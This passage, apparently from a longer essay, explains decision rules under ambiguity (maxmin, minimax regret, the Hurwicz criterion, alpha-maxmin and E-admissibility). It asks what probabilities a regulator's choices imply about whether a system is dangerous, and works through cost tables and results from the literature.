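They also show how to find the set using calculus. For someone who maximises expected utility, the probability of a state is the rate at which an option's value rises as its result in that state improves. For the regulator, this rate depends on the option. If the loss from proceeding with a dangerous system fell from 100 to 99, the value of Proceed would rise by 0.15. If the "dangerous" ticket paid 101 instead of 100, its value would rise by 0.01. With finitely many states, the set consists of these rates at every option where they exist, together with their weighted averages and limits.

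They call this set the person's perception of ambiguity, but admit that the method doesn't fully capture what the name suggests. A person who knows that the odds are unclear and decides to ignore this will never violate independence, so the method assigns her a single prior. People also often violate independence even when they know the probabilities, and the method counts every violation as ambiguity, which makes the set too large. They add that readers who dislike the name can choose another.

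Prices have a similar problem. Ghirardato and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Tversky in which 90 pedestrians in Berkeley priced pairs of opposite bets on the temperature in two cities. One bet in each pair was certain to pay $100. On average, the pedestrians offered about $41 for the San Francisco pair and $25 for the Istanbul pair. If we read these prices as the lowest probabilities they admitted, the credal set for San Francisco would be 59 percentage points wide. People across the bay are unlikely to be that unsure of the city's weather. The difference between the two cities is better evidence of ambiguity than either price.

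### Belief or caution?

Even if a chooser obeys every axiom, her credal set can be hard for an observer to interpret. Someone who knows nothing about Ellsberg's urn B might admit every proportion of black balls from 0 to 100%. Under maxmin, she would then prefer betting on black from an urn with one black ball in a hundred to betting on black from urn B. Hill reports this as a common complaint against the rule, and the usual answer is that the credal set need not match the available information. She may, for instance, use 40% to 60%, and so value a bet on urn B at 40.

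She might use that set because she believes that urns seldom have lopsided contents. Or she might have no such belief and be less cautious than maxmin requires, giving some weight to the best prior as well as the worst, as the Hurwicz rule allows. The table shows three people who value a bet on either colour at 40.

| Probabilities of black she admits | Weight on the worst | Weight on the best |
|---|---|---|
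| 40% to 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% to 70% | 75% | 25% |
| 0% to 100% | 60% | 40% |

These three agree on every choice among options that depend only on the colour of the ball from urn B. The method of Ghirardato and colleagues would assign all of them the set from 40% to 60%. In general, if a person admits probabilities from *l* to *h* and puts weight *w* on the worst, the probabilities at which she values a bet on an event and a bet against it add up to

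1 − (2*w* − 1)(*h* − *l*).

The shortfall from 1 equals a measure of caution multiplied by the width of the range. We can infer this product from bets on this event, but not the two factors separately.

Hill draws attention to a theorem that suggests the mixture is built into maxmin. One person is more averse to uncertainty than another if, whenever she likes an uncertain option at least as much as a sure amount, the other person does too. If two people follow maxmin and have the same utilities, one is more averse than the other exactly when her credal set contains the other's. Economists generally regard this aversion as a taste, like a dislike of risk, but under maxmin a difference in taste appears as a difference in the set of probabilities.

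This matters for public decisions, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and elected politicians the values. If scientists gave the regulator a range of 1% to 15% inferred from their choices, she could not tell how much of the 15% reflected evidence and how much reflected their own caution. If she then applied maxmin to the range, she might count caution twice.

Several researchers have tried to separate the two. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets*, a 2019 paper revised in 2024, infers a person's "belief interval" from her preferences for mixing bets. In a simple case, she can divide a stake between a bet on an event and a bet against it. Someone with a single prior puts the whole stake on one side, except at one ratio between the prizes. A maxmin chooser splits the stake so that she gets the same amount either way over a range of ratios, and that range reveals both limits of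 her set. This works if she is known to be a maxmin chooser. Otherwise, the split does not show which of the three people in the table she is, because all three would split the stake over the same range.

In *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill aim to avoid such strong assumptions. Some earlier methods assumed that a person's range derives from one precise probability in her mind, which is least plausible when she would want a range. Their method identifies her probability interval from her choices without this assumption, and they tested it in three experiments with real incentives. Any method of this kind has to use more than bets for and against the event itself, because those bets can't distinguish the rows of the table.

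*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) models people as choosing, at a cost, how much ambiguity to perceive. Maxmin with a fixed credal set is the special case in which only one perception is available. In that case, a person doesn't care whether a lottery decides between options before she evaluates them, while others in the model may care. If people do adjust their perceptions this way, the credal set recovered from one group of choices may not be the one they would use for the next.

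## Do minimax-regret choices imply stable odds?

Under minimax regret, adding an option to the menu can change how a person ranks the others, so the probability her choice implies may change even though she has learned nothing about the world. Under minimax and maxmin expected utility, adding an option never changes how she ranks the others.

Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951. It compares each option with the best one on the menu in each state. If the system is safe, Proceed is the best option, so restricting has a regret of 10. If the system is dangerous, Restrict is the best option, so proceeding has a regret of 90.

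| | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Restrict | 10 | 0 | 10 |

She restricts, as she would under minimax, and the implied interval for danger is again 10% to 100%.

The two rules differ when one state is bad whatever she does. Suppose a dangerous system would cost 1,000 if she proceeded and 999 if she restricted, while restricting a safe system would cost 500. Minimax selects Restrict, to save 1 in the dangerous state. Minimax regret selects Proceed, whose largest regret is 1, compared with 500 for Restrict. Anderson and Zachary think this is a good reason for planners to prefer minimax regret. They also drew costs at random for three options in two scenarios, and the average cost was 0.343 under minimax and 0.329 under minimax regret. The gain is small, and the simulated costs were independent of each other, which the costs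 of real policies seldom are.

With two options and two states, minimax regret always makes the same choice as minimizing expected cost with a 50% prior on each state. Both rules choose Restrict exactly when it adds less cost in the safe state than it saves in the dangerous one. An observer who saw the regulator choose only from such menus might conclude that she had a stable prior.

### Dividing the shares

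Suppose the regulator oversees many similar systems, all safe or all dangerous, and can restrict a share *r* of them. Her regret is 10*r* if they are safe and 90(1 − *r*) if they are dangerous. Her maximum regret is smallest when these are equal, at *r* = 90%, where both are 9. A prior can justify dividing the systems only if Proceed and Restrict have the same expected cost under it, so the implied probability of danger is exactly 10%, the break-even point. This is also the least favourable prior, as we would expect from the general minimax theorem.

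Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the general formula for two options, *a* and *b*. Let *M*ₐ be the most by which *a* beats *b* in any state, and *M*_b the most by which *b* beats *a*. The share that goes to *b* is

*M*_b / (*M*ₐ + *M*_b),

and the largest regret is *M*ₐ*M*_b / (*M*ₐ + *M*_b). If each option is better in some state, the share is always strictly between 0 and 1. A planner who cannot divide takes whichever option has the smaller largest regret, and for the regulator this raises the figure from 9 to 10.

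The formula depends only on the extremes. If a standard treatment cures 40% of patients and a new one cures somewhere between 20% and 90%, *M*ₐ is 20 points and *M*_b is 50, so five patients in seven receive the new treatment. When the planner is treating a population, Manski calls this diversification, and the mathematics is the same as for a lottery. By contrast, a planner who maximises expected welfare has no reason to diversify unless the treatments are exactly tied.

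The implied probability can mislead an observer. A regulator who restricts 90% of systems acts as if the probability of danger were 10%. If a dangerous system cost 1,000 instead of 100, she would restrict 99% of them, yet the implied probability would fall to 1%. Both probabilities depend only on the costs, not on her beliefs about danger. A prior of 10% also doesn't explain why she restricts 90% of the systems, because under that prior restricting any share of them has the same expected cost.

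Manski argues for minimax regret without relying on a prior. In *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions* (Manski, 2019), he says that there is no clearly best way to choose among options that are not dominated. Regret measures how far an option falls short of the best one available in each state, so the option with the smallest maximum regret is "uniformly nearest to optimal". He contrasts this with medical trials, where researchers typically fix the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5% and the chance of wrongly rejecting it at 20%, whatever harm each mistake would do. Minimising the largest regret takes account of both the probability and the size of each mistake. This is a strong argument against the conventional tests, but it has a gap as an argument for minimax regret in general, because "optimal" means optimal among the options on the menu, and somebody has to decide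 which options to include.

### A third option

Suppose a company proposes that the regulator accelerate rather than just proceed. Accelerating gains 95 if the system is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous.

| | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
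| Accelerate | −95 | 200 | 0 | 190 | 190 |

If the regulator must pick one option, minimax regret now selects Proceed. She rejects Accelerate, but adding it to the menu has reversed her ranking of the other two options, even though the evidence about danger has not changed.

No prior justifies the new choice, Proceed. It has a lower expected cost than Restrict only if the probability of danger is below 10%, and a lower one than Accelerate only if that probability is above 48.7%. Adding the third option therefore changes the interval of probabilities implied by her choice from 10%–100% to an empty one.

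If she can divide the systems, she restricts 64.4% of them and accelerates the other 35.6%. This mixture gains 27 if the systems are safe and loses 78 if they are dangerous, so it dominates Proceed, which drops out. The mixture minimises expected loss when Restrict and Accelerate are tied, so its implied probability is 105/295, or 35.6%, compared with 10% for the choice from the original menu. Allowing mixtures ensures that some prior fits each choice, but not that the same prior fits both.

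The implied probability can also move the other way. If Accelerate led to a loss of 200,000 in the dangerous state instead of 200, a regulator who could divide the systems would proceed with nearly all of them, and the implied probability of danger would be about 0.05%. Making a proposal more disastrous would therefore make her act as if disaster were much less likely. Accelerate would still be the best option in the safe state, where restricting now falls 105 short of it, but it would be too dangerous to use for more than a tiny share of the systems. Proceeding would then be the least harmful way to limit her regret if the systems turn out to be safe.

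### Planted options

Anderson and Zachary prove that this weakness is general. Their first lemma says that if an option is the single cheapest in at least one scenario, somebody can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable new option to the menu. The new option should be even cheaper in that scenario, so that every other option has a large regret there, and so expensive in the remaining scenarios that it does not win itself. (Applied literally to the regulator, their recipe produces an option that gains 90 if the system is safe and costs 100 if it is dangerous. This ties with Proceed, and any additional cost in the dangerous state breaks the tie.)

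Each of the regulator's two original options is the best in one state, so a lobbyist who could add to the menu could obtain either result without lying about the probability of danger, or even mentioning it. Planners can make this harder by measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, and Anderson and Zachary note that the lemma then fails. But in the regulator's case, median regret also selects Restrict from the original menu and Proceed once Accelerate is added.

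Menus can matter even if nobody is trying to manipulate them. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", in its yearly review of which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary construct an example with three projects whose costs simply add up, where negative numbers are savings:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | −1 | −1 | 1 |
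| Project Y | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Project Z | 0 | 3 | −2 |

If all three projects are available, the planner builds only Y, with a largest regret of 2. If Z is withdrawn, she builds X and Y, with a largest regret of 1. She would not have built Z anyway, but its withdrawal changes her decision about X. Since X is worth building only if its expected cost is negative, building only Y from the full list implies that scenario C has a probability of 50% to 60%, while building X and Y from the shorter list implies 50% or less. No probability of C other than exactly 50% fits both decisions.

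Minimax regret can also produce cycles when a planner compares options in pairs. Consider these costs:

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| *y* | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| *z* | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If only *x* and *y* are available, the largest regret is 2 for *x* and 3 for *y*, so she picks *x*. For the same reason she picks *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. If a committee with these preferences voted on two options at a time, its chair could get any of the three by choosing the order of the votes. No prior could produce this cycle, because it would give each option a single expected cost, and *x* cannot have a lower expected cost than *y*, *y* a lower one than *z*, and *z* a lower one than *x*.

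The second lemma concerns rules that avoid these problems. Suppose a planner has at least three options and scores each by some continuous function of its regrets that never improves when a regret increases. If changing the costs of a third option never alters her ranking of the other two, she ranks the options by expected cost under some prior.

The proof varies the cost of the third option. If that option is already the cheapest in one state and becomes cheaper there, the regrets of the other two rise by the same amount in that state, but their ranking must not change. Repeating this in every state shows that adding the same numbers to the regrets of two options never changes which one the planner prefers. Sets of regrets that she considers equally bad must therefore lie on flat, parallel surfaces. The slope of these surfaces gives each state a non-negative weight, and the weights form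 a prior once they are scaled to add up to 1. The planner is minimising expected regret under that prior. Expected regret is expected cost minus the expected cost of the best option in each state. The amount subtracted is the same whatever she picks, so she is also minimising expected cost.

A planner who cares only about regrets must therefore either have a prior or accept a ranking that depends on the menu. The lemma does not cover minimax or maxmin expected utility, which depend on costs rather than regrets, so it does not show that everyone needs a prior.

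### Is menu dependence a mistake?

In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, the economist Ken Binmore calls minimax regret "a non-starter for a theory of rational decision" because it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that unchosen options should not affect the choice. Defenders of the rule reply that every alternative to expected utility must violate some appealing principle.

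Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, set out the tradeoff by comparing the axioms each rule satisfies. Expected utility satisfies both menu independence and the original independence axiom, under which mixing two options with a third never reverses their ranking. Maxmin expected utility keeps menu independence but violates the original axiom, as Ellsberg's chooser did when she hedged her bets. Minimax regret gives up menu independence. It still satisfies the original axiom when every option on the menu is mixed evenly with the same third option, because the third option's contribution cancels out and all regrets are halved, leaving the ranking unchanged.

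Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives to identify ambiguity. An observer could then tell from the regulator's switch that she perceives the odds of danger as ambiguous. His axioms still limit how the menu can affect her choice. If a new option is no better in any state than the best existing one for that state, adding it cannot change her choice unless she picks it. This restriction does not apply to Accelerate, which is the best option if the system is safe. An official who wanted to prevent manipulation would therefore need to check only proposals claimed to be the best in some scenario, although these are probably the ones that companies most want considered.

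A different defence appeals to how people feel after the event. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi 2008) models a person who anticipates regret and also judges some states more likely than others. Special cases include minimax regret over a set of priors and a smooth model in which her aversion to regret is less extreme. For public officials, regret can take the form of public blame. An inquiry may well ask what else they could have done, and if Accelerate was available, critics can blame them for rejecting it.

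But anticipating regret is not enough by itself to justify the regulator's choice. If the harm from regret is proportional to its size, minimising expected harm is the same as minimising expected cost, and no prior justifies Proceed. She must find large regrets disproportionately bad. Suppose the harm grows with the cube of regret, so that doubling a regret makes it eight times as bad. Then Proceed is the best of the three options if danger has a probability between 12% and 29%, and Restrict is the better of the original two if it has a probability above about 0.14%. A regulator who always put the probability at 20% would restrict with the first menu and proceed with the second. (If harm grew only with the square of regret, still no prior would justify Proceed.)

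So her odds could be stable if she strongly dislikes large regrets in themselves. This defence is plausible for an official who expects to face an inquiry. It is less plausible for the public, who are harmed by a dangerous system and gain nothing if the regulator's choice was close to the best option on a list.

Even a defender of minimax regret must say which options regret is measured against. Suppose the regulator rules out Accelerate on Monday and decides between the remaining options on Tuesday. If she measures regret against those two, she restricts, although on Monday she planned to proceed. If she still counts Accelerate, she proceeds. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, prove that people who keep forgone options on the menu never reverse their plans like this as long as they learn nothing new. They argue that this can explain why some people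 avoid procrastination. However, two regulators with the same evidence and the same remaining options could then choose differently, only because one of them had earlier turned down another option. If new information arrives, consistency requires a condition on the set of priors in addition to keeping the old menu.

### Weighting the priors

Plain minimax regret is also unaffected by evidence that makes a state less likely without ruling it out. One can extend it to a credal set by choosing the option whose largest expected regret across the set is smallest, but each prior then counts either fully or not at all. Halpern and Leung instead give each prior a weight from 0 to 1, with at least one prior at 1. They multiply an option's expected regret under each prior by that prior's weight, and choose the option whose largest result is smallest. This is the same as minimax expected regret over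 the set if all the weights are 1, and the rule reduces to maximizing expected utility if the set has only one prior.

In their example, a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. Either one cupcake is broken, which the client will accept, or ten are, which the client will not. Continuing is worth 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second. Going back is worth nothing in either case. Checking the cupcakes first is worth 5,001 in the first case and −4,999 in the second. Checking has the smallest maximum regret, 4,999, compared with 10,000 for each of the other options.

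A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cakes are intact. If the robot's credal set consists of one hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to one broken cake and another that assigns probability 1 to ten, updating each separately changes neither. If the hypotheses are weighted, the weight of the second falls from 1 to about 0.39, because the report had a 90% chance of being true if one cake was broken and about a 35% chance if ten were. The weighted regret of continuing is then about 3,900, less than the 4,999 for checking, so the robot should continue. With enough observations from a stable source, the weights concentrate on the prior closest to the truth and the rule converges on maximizing expected utility.

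These weights resemble probabilities, and Halpern and Leung update them in much the same way, but the rule uses them differently. Suppose the regulator weights two hypotheses, that the system is certainly safe and that it is certainly dangerous, with the weights scaled to add up to 100%. With the original menu, she restricts when the weight on danger is above 10%, just as if it were a probability. With Accelerate on the menu, she accelerates when the weight is below 33%, proceeds when it is between 33% and 54%, and restricts when it is above 54%. Someone who used the same numbers as probabilities would switch directly from Accelerate to Restrict at 35.6% and would never proceed. Weighting therefore lets evidence influence the decision, but until the evidence is nearly conclusive, an observer who doesn't know the menu still cannot infer the regulator's odds from her choice.

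### The price of another study

Similar shifts occur when the new option is to gather more evidence. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) considers a researcher who has estimated a policy's net benefit with a known standard error. She can adopt the policy, reject it, or pay for a second study and then decide. Under minimax regret, she should decide at once if her estimate is far enough from zero, and otherwise buy the study. The threshold for deciding at once falls as the study's cost rises. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the second study would be as precise as the first, minimax regret gives the same threshold only if the study costs about 0.15% of a standard error, measured in the same units as the benefit.

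Epanomeritakis and Viviano show that the rule is also the best under every least favourable prior for the size of the benefit. We can calculate such a prior from their formula in two extreme cases. If the second study is prohibitively expensive, the researcher adopts the policy when her estimate is positive. Her expected regret is largest when the true benefit is about 0.75 standard errors above or below zero, because mistakes about larger effects cause more regret but are much rarer. A prior that gives each of these two values a 50% probability is least favourable. If the second study is free and as precise as the first, she always runs it, and the two values become 0.53 standard errors above and below zero.

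A researcher's opinion of a policy should not depend on the price of a study, because the price is not evidence about whether the policy works. However, the least favourable prior does depend on the price. It would be easy to prove under one fixed prior that a more expensive study makes an immediate decision more attractive, but Epanomeritakis and Viviano needed a longer argument because each price has its own least favourable priors.

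## Is the Hurwicz optimism weight a probability?

Maxmin expected utility can give up a large possible gain for a slightly better worst case. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) compares two options whose expected utility depends on the prior. The first option's expected utility lies between 4.8 and 6, and the second's lies between 4.7 and 950. Maxmin expected utility selects the first because its minimum is 0.1 higher.

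In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for people who have too little evidence to assign probabilities. They should score each option as

α × (its worst result) + (1 − α) × (its best result)

and choose the highest score. The chooser sets α somewhere between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the rule is minimax, and at α = 0 only the best result counts. Applied to the two ranges above, the rule selects the second option unless α is above about 99.99%. Some authors swap the symbols, but here α is always the weight on the worst result and 1 − α is the optimism weight.

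The two weights add up to 1, so the score looks like an expected utility in which the worst result has probability α.

### Menus on which α works like a probability

Proceeding costs the regulator 100 at worst and nothing at best, so with weight α on the worst case, its score, measured as a cost, is 100α. Restricting costs 10 either way, so she restricts when α is at least 10%, which is also the break-even probability of danger. If restricting averts only half the harm, its score is 10 + 50α and she restricts when α is at least 20%, which again equals the break-even probability.

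The figures match because both options do worst in the same state. When there are two states and every option costs at least as much in the dangerous state as in the safe one, the Hurwicz score is the expected cost with α as the probability of danger. A regulator who sets α at 15% then always agrees with a colleague who believes that danger has a 15% chance.

At α = 50% the agreement extends to every menu with two states. The worst and best results then count equally, so it doesn't matter which state produces which, and the regulator chooses as if danger had a probability of 50%.

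### A menu on which it does not

Suppose the regulator cannot legally restrict the system but can order the developer to rebuild it. Rebuilding costs 30 if the system was safe and 10 if it was dangerous, because a dangerous system would have needed much of the work anyway.

| | Cost if safe | Cost if dangerous | Hurwicz score | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 100α | 100*p* |
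| Rebuild | 30 | 10 | 10 + 20α | 30 − 20*p* |

The Hurwicz rule favours Rebuild once α exceeds 12.5%, whereas minimising expected cost favours it only once the probability of danger, *p*, exceeds 25%. The thresholds differ because the Hurwicz rule applies α to whichever state is worst for each option. At α = 12.5%, the regulator evaluates Proceed as if danger had a 12.5% chance, and Rebuild as if it had an 87.5% chance.

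No single prior fits all the choices of a regulator with an α of 15%. She would order the rebuild, which implies that danger has a probability of at least 25%. But if she could restrict the system instead, at a cost of 16, she would rather proceed, which implies a probability of at most 16%.

Bets on the two states show the difference more clearly. If she has no other stake, the same regulator will pay up to 85 for a ticket that pays 100 if the system is dangerous, and the same for a ticket that pays 100 if it is safe. Binmore treats the Hurwicz rule as a way to construct a "surrogate probability" for an event, by taking a weighted average of the lowest and highest probabilities that the chooser's information allows. With no information these are 0 and 100%, so danger and safety each get a surrogate probability of 85%. A 15% chance of danger is an alarming estimate, but a person who sets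 α at 15% is an extreme optimist. She restricts only because none of her options here would turn out better if the system were dangerous than if it were safe.

### Why only the extremes count

Hurwicz cared less about his formula than about the wider class of rules that look only at best and worst results, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi. A rule in this class might, for instance, give more weight to the worst result the further it lies below the best. Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (online 2011), offered a characterisation of complete ignorance from which this class follows. The blog post simplifies their conditions:

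- The chooser's ranking is transitive, and she never ranks an option below one that it matches or beats in every state. If it beats the other in every state, she prefers it.
- Swapping an option's results between states doesn't change how good it is.
- If two options do not distinguish between two of the states, merging those states into one does not change how she ranks the options.

An option that gives utilities of 0, 0 and 1 in three states is as good as one that gives 1, 1 and 0. Each gives the same utility in the first two states, so we can merge those states, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). These are equally good because one is the other with its results swapped. Swapping results also makes (1, 1, 0) as good as (0, 1, 1), so (0, 0, 1) is as good as (0, 1, 1). An option (0, x, 1), with x between 0 and 1, is no worse than (0, 0, 1) and no better than (0, 1, 1), so it must be as good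 as both, and only its worst and best results count.

*Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) notes that the conclusion also holds under weaker conditions. Deriving Hurwicz's formula itself, with a constant α, requires further conditions. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, characterised the formula using conditions that include the requirement that stretching the utility scale does not change the ranking. A single comparison then determines the weight, because 1 − α is the sure amount that the chooser values as much as an option with a worst result of 0 and a best result of 1.

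No prior satisfies both the swapping condition and the merging condition. Swapping requires every state to be equally probable. If the states are "safe" and "dangerous", danger has a probability of one half. If the regulator splits danger into "dangerous through accident" and "dangerous through misuse", its probability rises to two thirds, although merging requires that the split make no difference. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) concludes that there are convincing arguments against both equal probabilities and minimax regret when the chooser is ignorant, because each breaks one of Arrow and Hurwicz's axioms. It also concludes that their result strongly supports the Hurwicz rule. But this support depends on complete ignorance, and most regulators have some evidence. A regulator with any evidence that danger is less likely than safety has a reason to reject swapping.

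The rule also ignores outcomes between the best and the worst, which can lead to very poor choices. Suppose a system may be safe, faulty or dangerous. One monitoring scheme leads to losses of 0, 5 and 100 in these states, and another to losses of 0, 90 and 100. The Hurwicz rule is indifferent between them at any α, although the first scheme is never worse and is much better if the system is faulty. If the second scheme's loss in the dangerous state were 99 instead, the rule would prefer it at any α above zero. A prior justifies that choice only if it makes danger at least 85 times as likely as a fault.

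The blog post notes that the axioms contradict each other if the chooser must also prefer an option that is never worse and sometimes better. It credits the philosopher Johan Gustafsson with reaching the same result independently. A sequel, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), uses Gustafsson's argument to reject the merging condition and assigns a weight to every rank, from the worst result to the best. If no weight is zero, the chooser always prefers the better monitoring scheme. Her weights still belong to ranks and not to states, so she acts on a single prior only if all the weights are equal.

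A reader of the original post drew the more sceptical lesson that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases. The generalised rule does not really answer this, because it requires weights for the middle cases without supplying them.

### Weighing priors instead of outcomes

A second paper by Hurwicz in 1951 suggested a version for people who have some information about the probabilities. In its modern form, α-maxmin expected utility, the chooser has a credal set *C* and values an option *f* at

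*V*(*f*) = α × min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + (1 − α) × max over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

Maxmin expected utility is the case α = 1, and the original Hurwicz rule is the case in which *C* contains every prior.

Suppose the regulator admits probabilities of danger from 1% to 15% and puts a weight α of 75% on the worst case. Proceeding has an expected cost of 15 at the worst prior and 1 at the best, so she scores it at 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 1 = 11.5. She would restrict if restricting cost less than 11.5, as would someone who assigned danger a probability of 11.5%. That probability differs from both her α and the endpoints of her credal set. If she admitted every probability from 0 to 100%, she would need an α of 11.5% to switch at the same point.

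Economists often interpret α as a person's aversion to ambiguity and the credal set as the ambiguity she perceives. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) does so in a model of how such a person would price assets. But we cannot infer the two separately from her choices, just as we could not for the three people who valued bets on Ellsberg's urn at 40.

### Different pairs, same choices

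These three regulators make the same choice from every menu of options whose results depend only on whether the system is dangerous:

| α | Probabilities of danger she admits | Score of Proceed, as a cost | Value of a ticket that pays 100 if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% to 11.5% | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 1% to 15% | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| 71.9% | 0% to 16% | 11.5 | 4.5 |

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, worked out exactly which pairs are equivalent. A person's choices reveal whether her α is above or below one half. For each α that fits them, other than one half, they also determine one credal set. A less extreme α goes with a wider set. If α₁ is the smaller of two weights above one half, one obtains its credal set by stretching the other by a factor

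γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1) / (2α₁ − 1).

For weights of 75% and 100%, γ is 1.5. The narrower set runs from 4.5% to 11.5%, a width of 7 percentage points, and 1.5 times that width is 10.5 points. The wider set's upper limit is therefore 10.5 points above 4.5%, or 15%, and its lower limit is 10.5 points below 11.5%, or 1%.

The stretching has to stop when a probability reaches zero. For the three regulators, this happens at an α of 71.9%. An observer who knew all their choices could therefore still conclude that α is at least 71.9%, and that the credal set contains everything from 4.5% to 11.5% and nothing above 16%. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proves that the values of α that fit a person's choices form a closed interval. He also shows that, unless α is one half, the widest credal set includes a prior under which some event has probability zero.

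The split between α and the credal set matters when new evidence arrives. An example from Frick and colleagues has three states, which we can picture as a fault in component 1, 2 or 3 of a machine. Ann has an α of 75% and admits probabilities from 1/6 to 5/6 for component 1. Beth has an α of 100% and admits probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3. Both divide the remaining probability equally between the other two components. They agree on every choice, and both assign a value of 33.3 to a bet that pays 100 if the fault is in component 1.

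An engineer then rules out component 3. If both women update each of their priors by Bayes' rule, Ann's range for component 1 becomes 29% to 91% and Beth's becomes 50% to 80%. Ann now values the bet at 44.2 and Beth at 50, so Ann would exchange it for a sure 47 and Beth would not, a difference nobody could have predicted from their earlier choices.

### Attempts to separate them

The mixing test of Ghirardato and colleagues does not help, because it gives all three regulators the same set, 4.5% to 11.5%. Frick and colleagues cite a more general result that, with finitely many states, the credal set can equal the one from the test only if α is 0 or 1. Hartmann's axioms allow any α except one half, but an observer must specify α before checking whether a person's choices satisfy them.

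Frick and colleagues therefore use additional data. They distinguish the choices a person makes when she has to from the rankings she considers uncontroversial, which hold under every prior in her set. The regulator who admits probabilities from 1% to 15% finds it uncontroversial to restrict at a cost below 1 and to proceed at a cost above 15. Between those costs she has to choose without conviction, and she switches from restricting to proceeding at 11.5. The costs of 1 and 15 give the credal set, and the switching point gives α, since 11.5 lies 75% of the way from 1 to 15. Frick and colleagues suggest that a researcher might detect conviction by charging a small fee for the right to revise a choice later.

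Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, begin with a less demanding idea of conviction. A person ranks one option above another if both its worst and its best expected utility are higher. Suppose the regulator has the same credal set and compares two tickets. The first pays 100 if the system is safe, so its expected utility is between 85 and 99. The second pays 600 if the system is dangerous, so its expected utility is between 6 and 90. The regulator would rank the first above the second. Frick and colleagues would leave them unranked, because the second is worth more if the probability of danger is 15%. When such a person must also choose between options she cannot rank, and her forced choices satisfy standard conditions, she follows α-maxmin with a unique α.

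A third method compares a person's own uncertainty with uncertainty described to her. Hill (2019), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, uses urns of 100 balls for which she knows only a range for the number of red balls, such as 25 to 75. The experimenter looks for an urn that makes her indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting against red. For the regulator with an α of 75%, this urn has between 1 and 15 red balls. Her α affects the bets on the urn and the bets on danger equally, so it cancels out, and the urn's range reveals her credal set.

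Hill's method assumes that she is as averse to a range an experimenter announces as to one she has formed herself. She might be more averse to the announced range, because the experimenter could have filled the urn to her disadvantage, whereas nobody betting against her chose whether the AI system is dangerous.

None of these methods applies to an ordinary policy decision, where an observer sees only what the government chose. That choice may not even show which rule the government used. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ever since Ellsberg* that maxmin, α-maxmin and several other theories can all produce the same investment choices, with people holding equal amounts of two ambiguous assets over a range of prices.

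The problem is smaller if the credal set comes from an outside source. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts α-maxmin because the model takes a set of distributions as an input and needs no prior over them. If a scientific panel published a range of 1% to 15% and the regulator switched from restricting to proceeding at a cost of 11.5, an observer could compute an α of 75%. That figure would be wrong if the regulator privately trusted a different range.

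## What do rules that permit several options say about the odds?

The rules discussed so far give every option a score, so they leave the regulator with one choice unless options tie for the best score. Two other rules for credal sets only forbid some options and often permit several.

E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. The statistician Peter Walley endorsed a looser rule, maximality, which permits any option that no single rival beats under every prior. The philosopher Isaac Levi defends E-admissibility against maximality in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999).

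Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare E-admissibility and maximality with maxmin expected utility, which they call by its statistical name, Gamma-maximin. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, because an option that is best under some prior has no rival that is better under all of them. A maxmin choice is also maximal, because a rival that was better under every prior would have a better worst case. But a maxmin choice need not be E-admissible.

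### Proceed, Restrict and Accelerate

Suppose the regulator allows any probability of danger from 5% to 60%, and her options again include Accelerate, which gains 95 if the system is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous.

| | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 60% | Best of the three | E-admissible | Maximal | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 5 | 60 | never | no | yes | no |
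| Restrict | 10 | 10 | above 35.6% | yes | yes | yes |
| Accelerate | −80 | 82 | below 35.6% | yes | yes | no |

Proceed is maximal because neither rival beats it throughout the range. It beats Restrict at probabilities below 10%, and it beats Accelerate at probabilities above 48.7%. But, as before, no prior makes it the best of the three.

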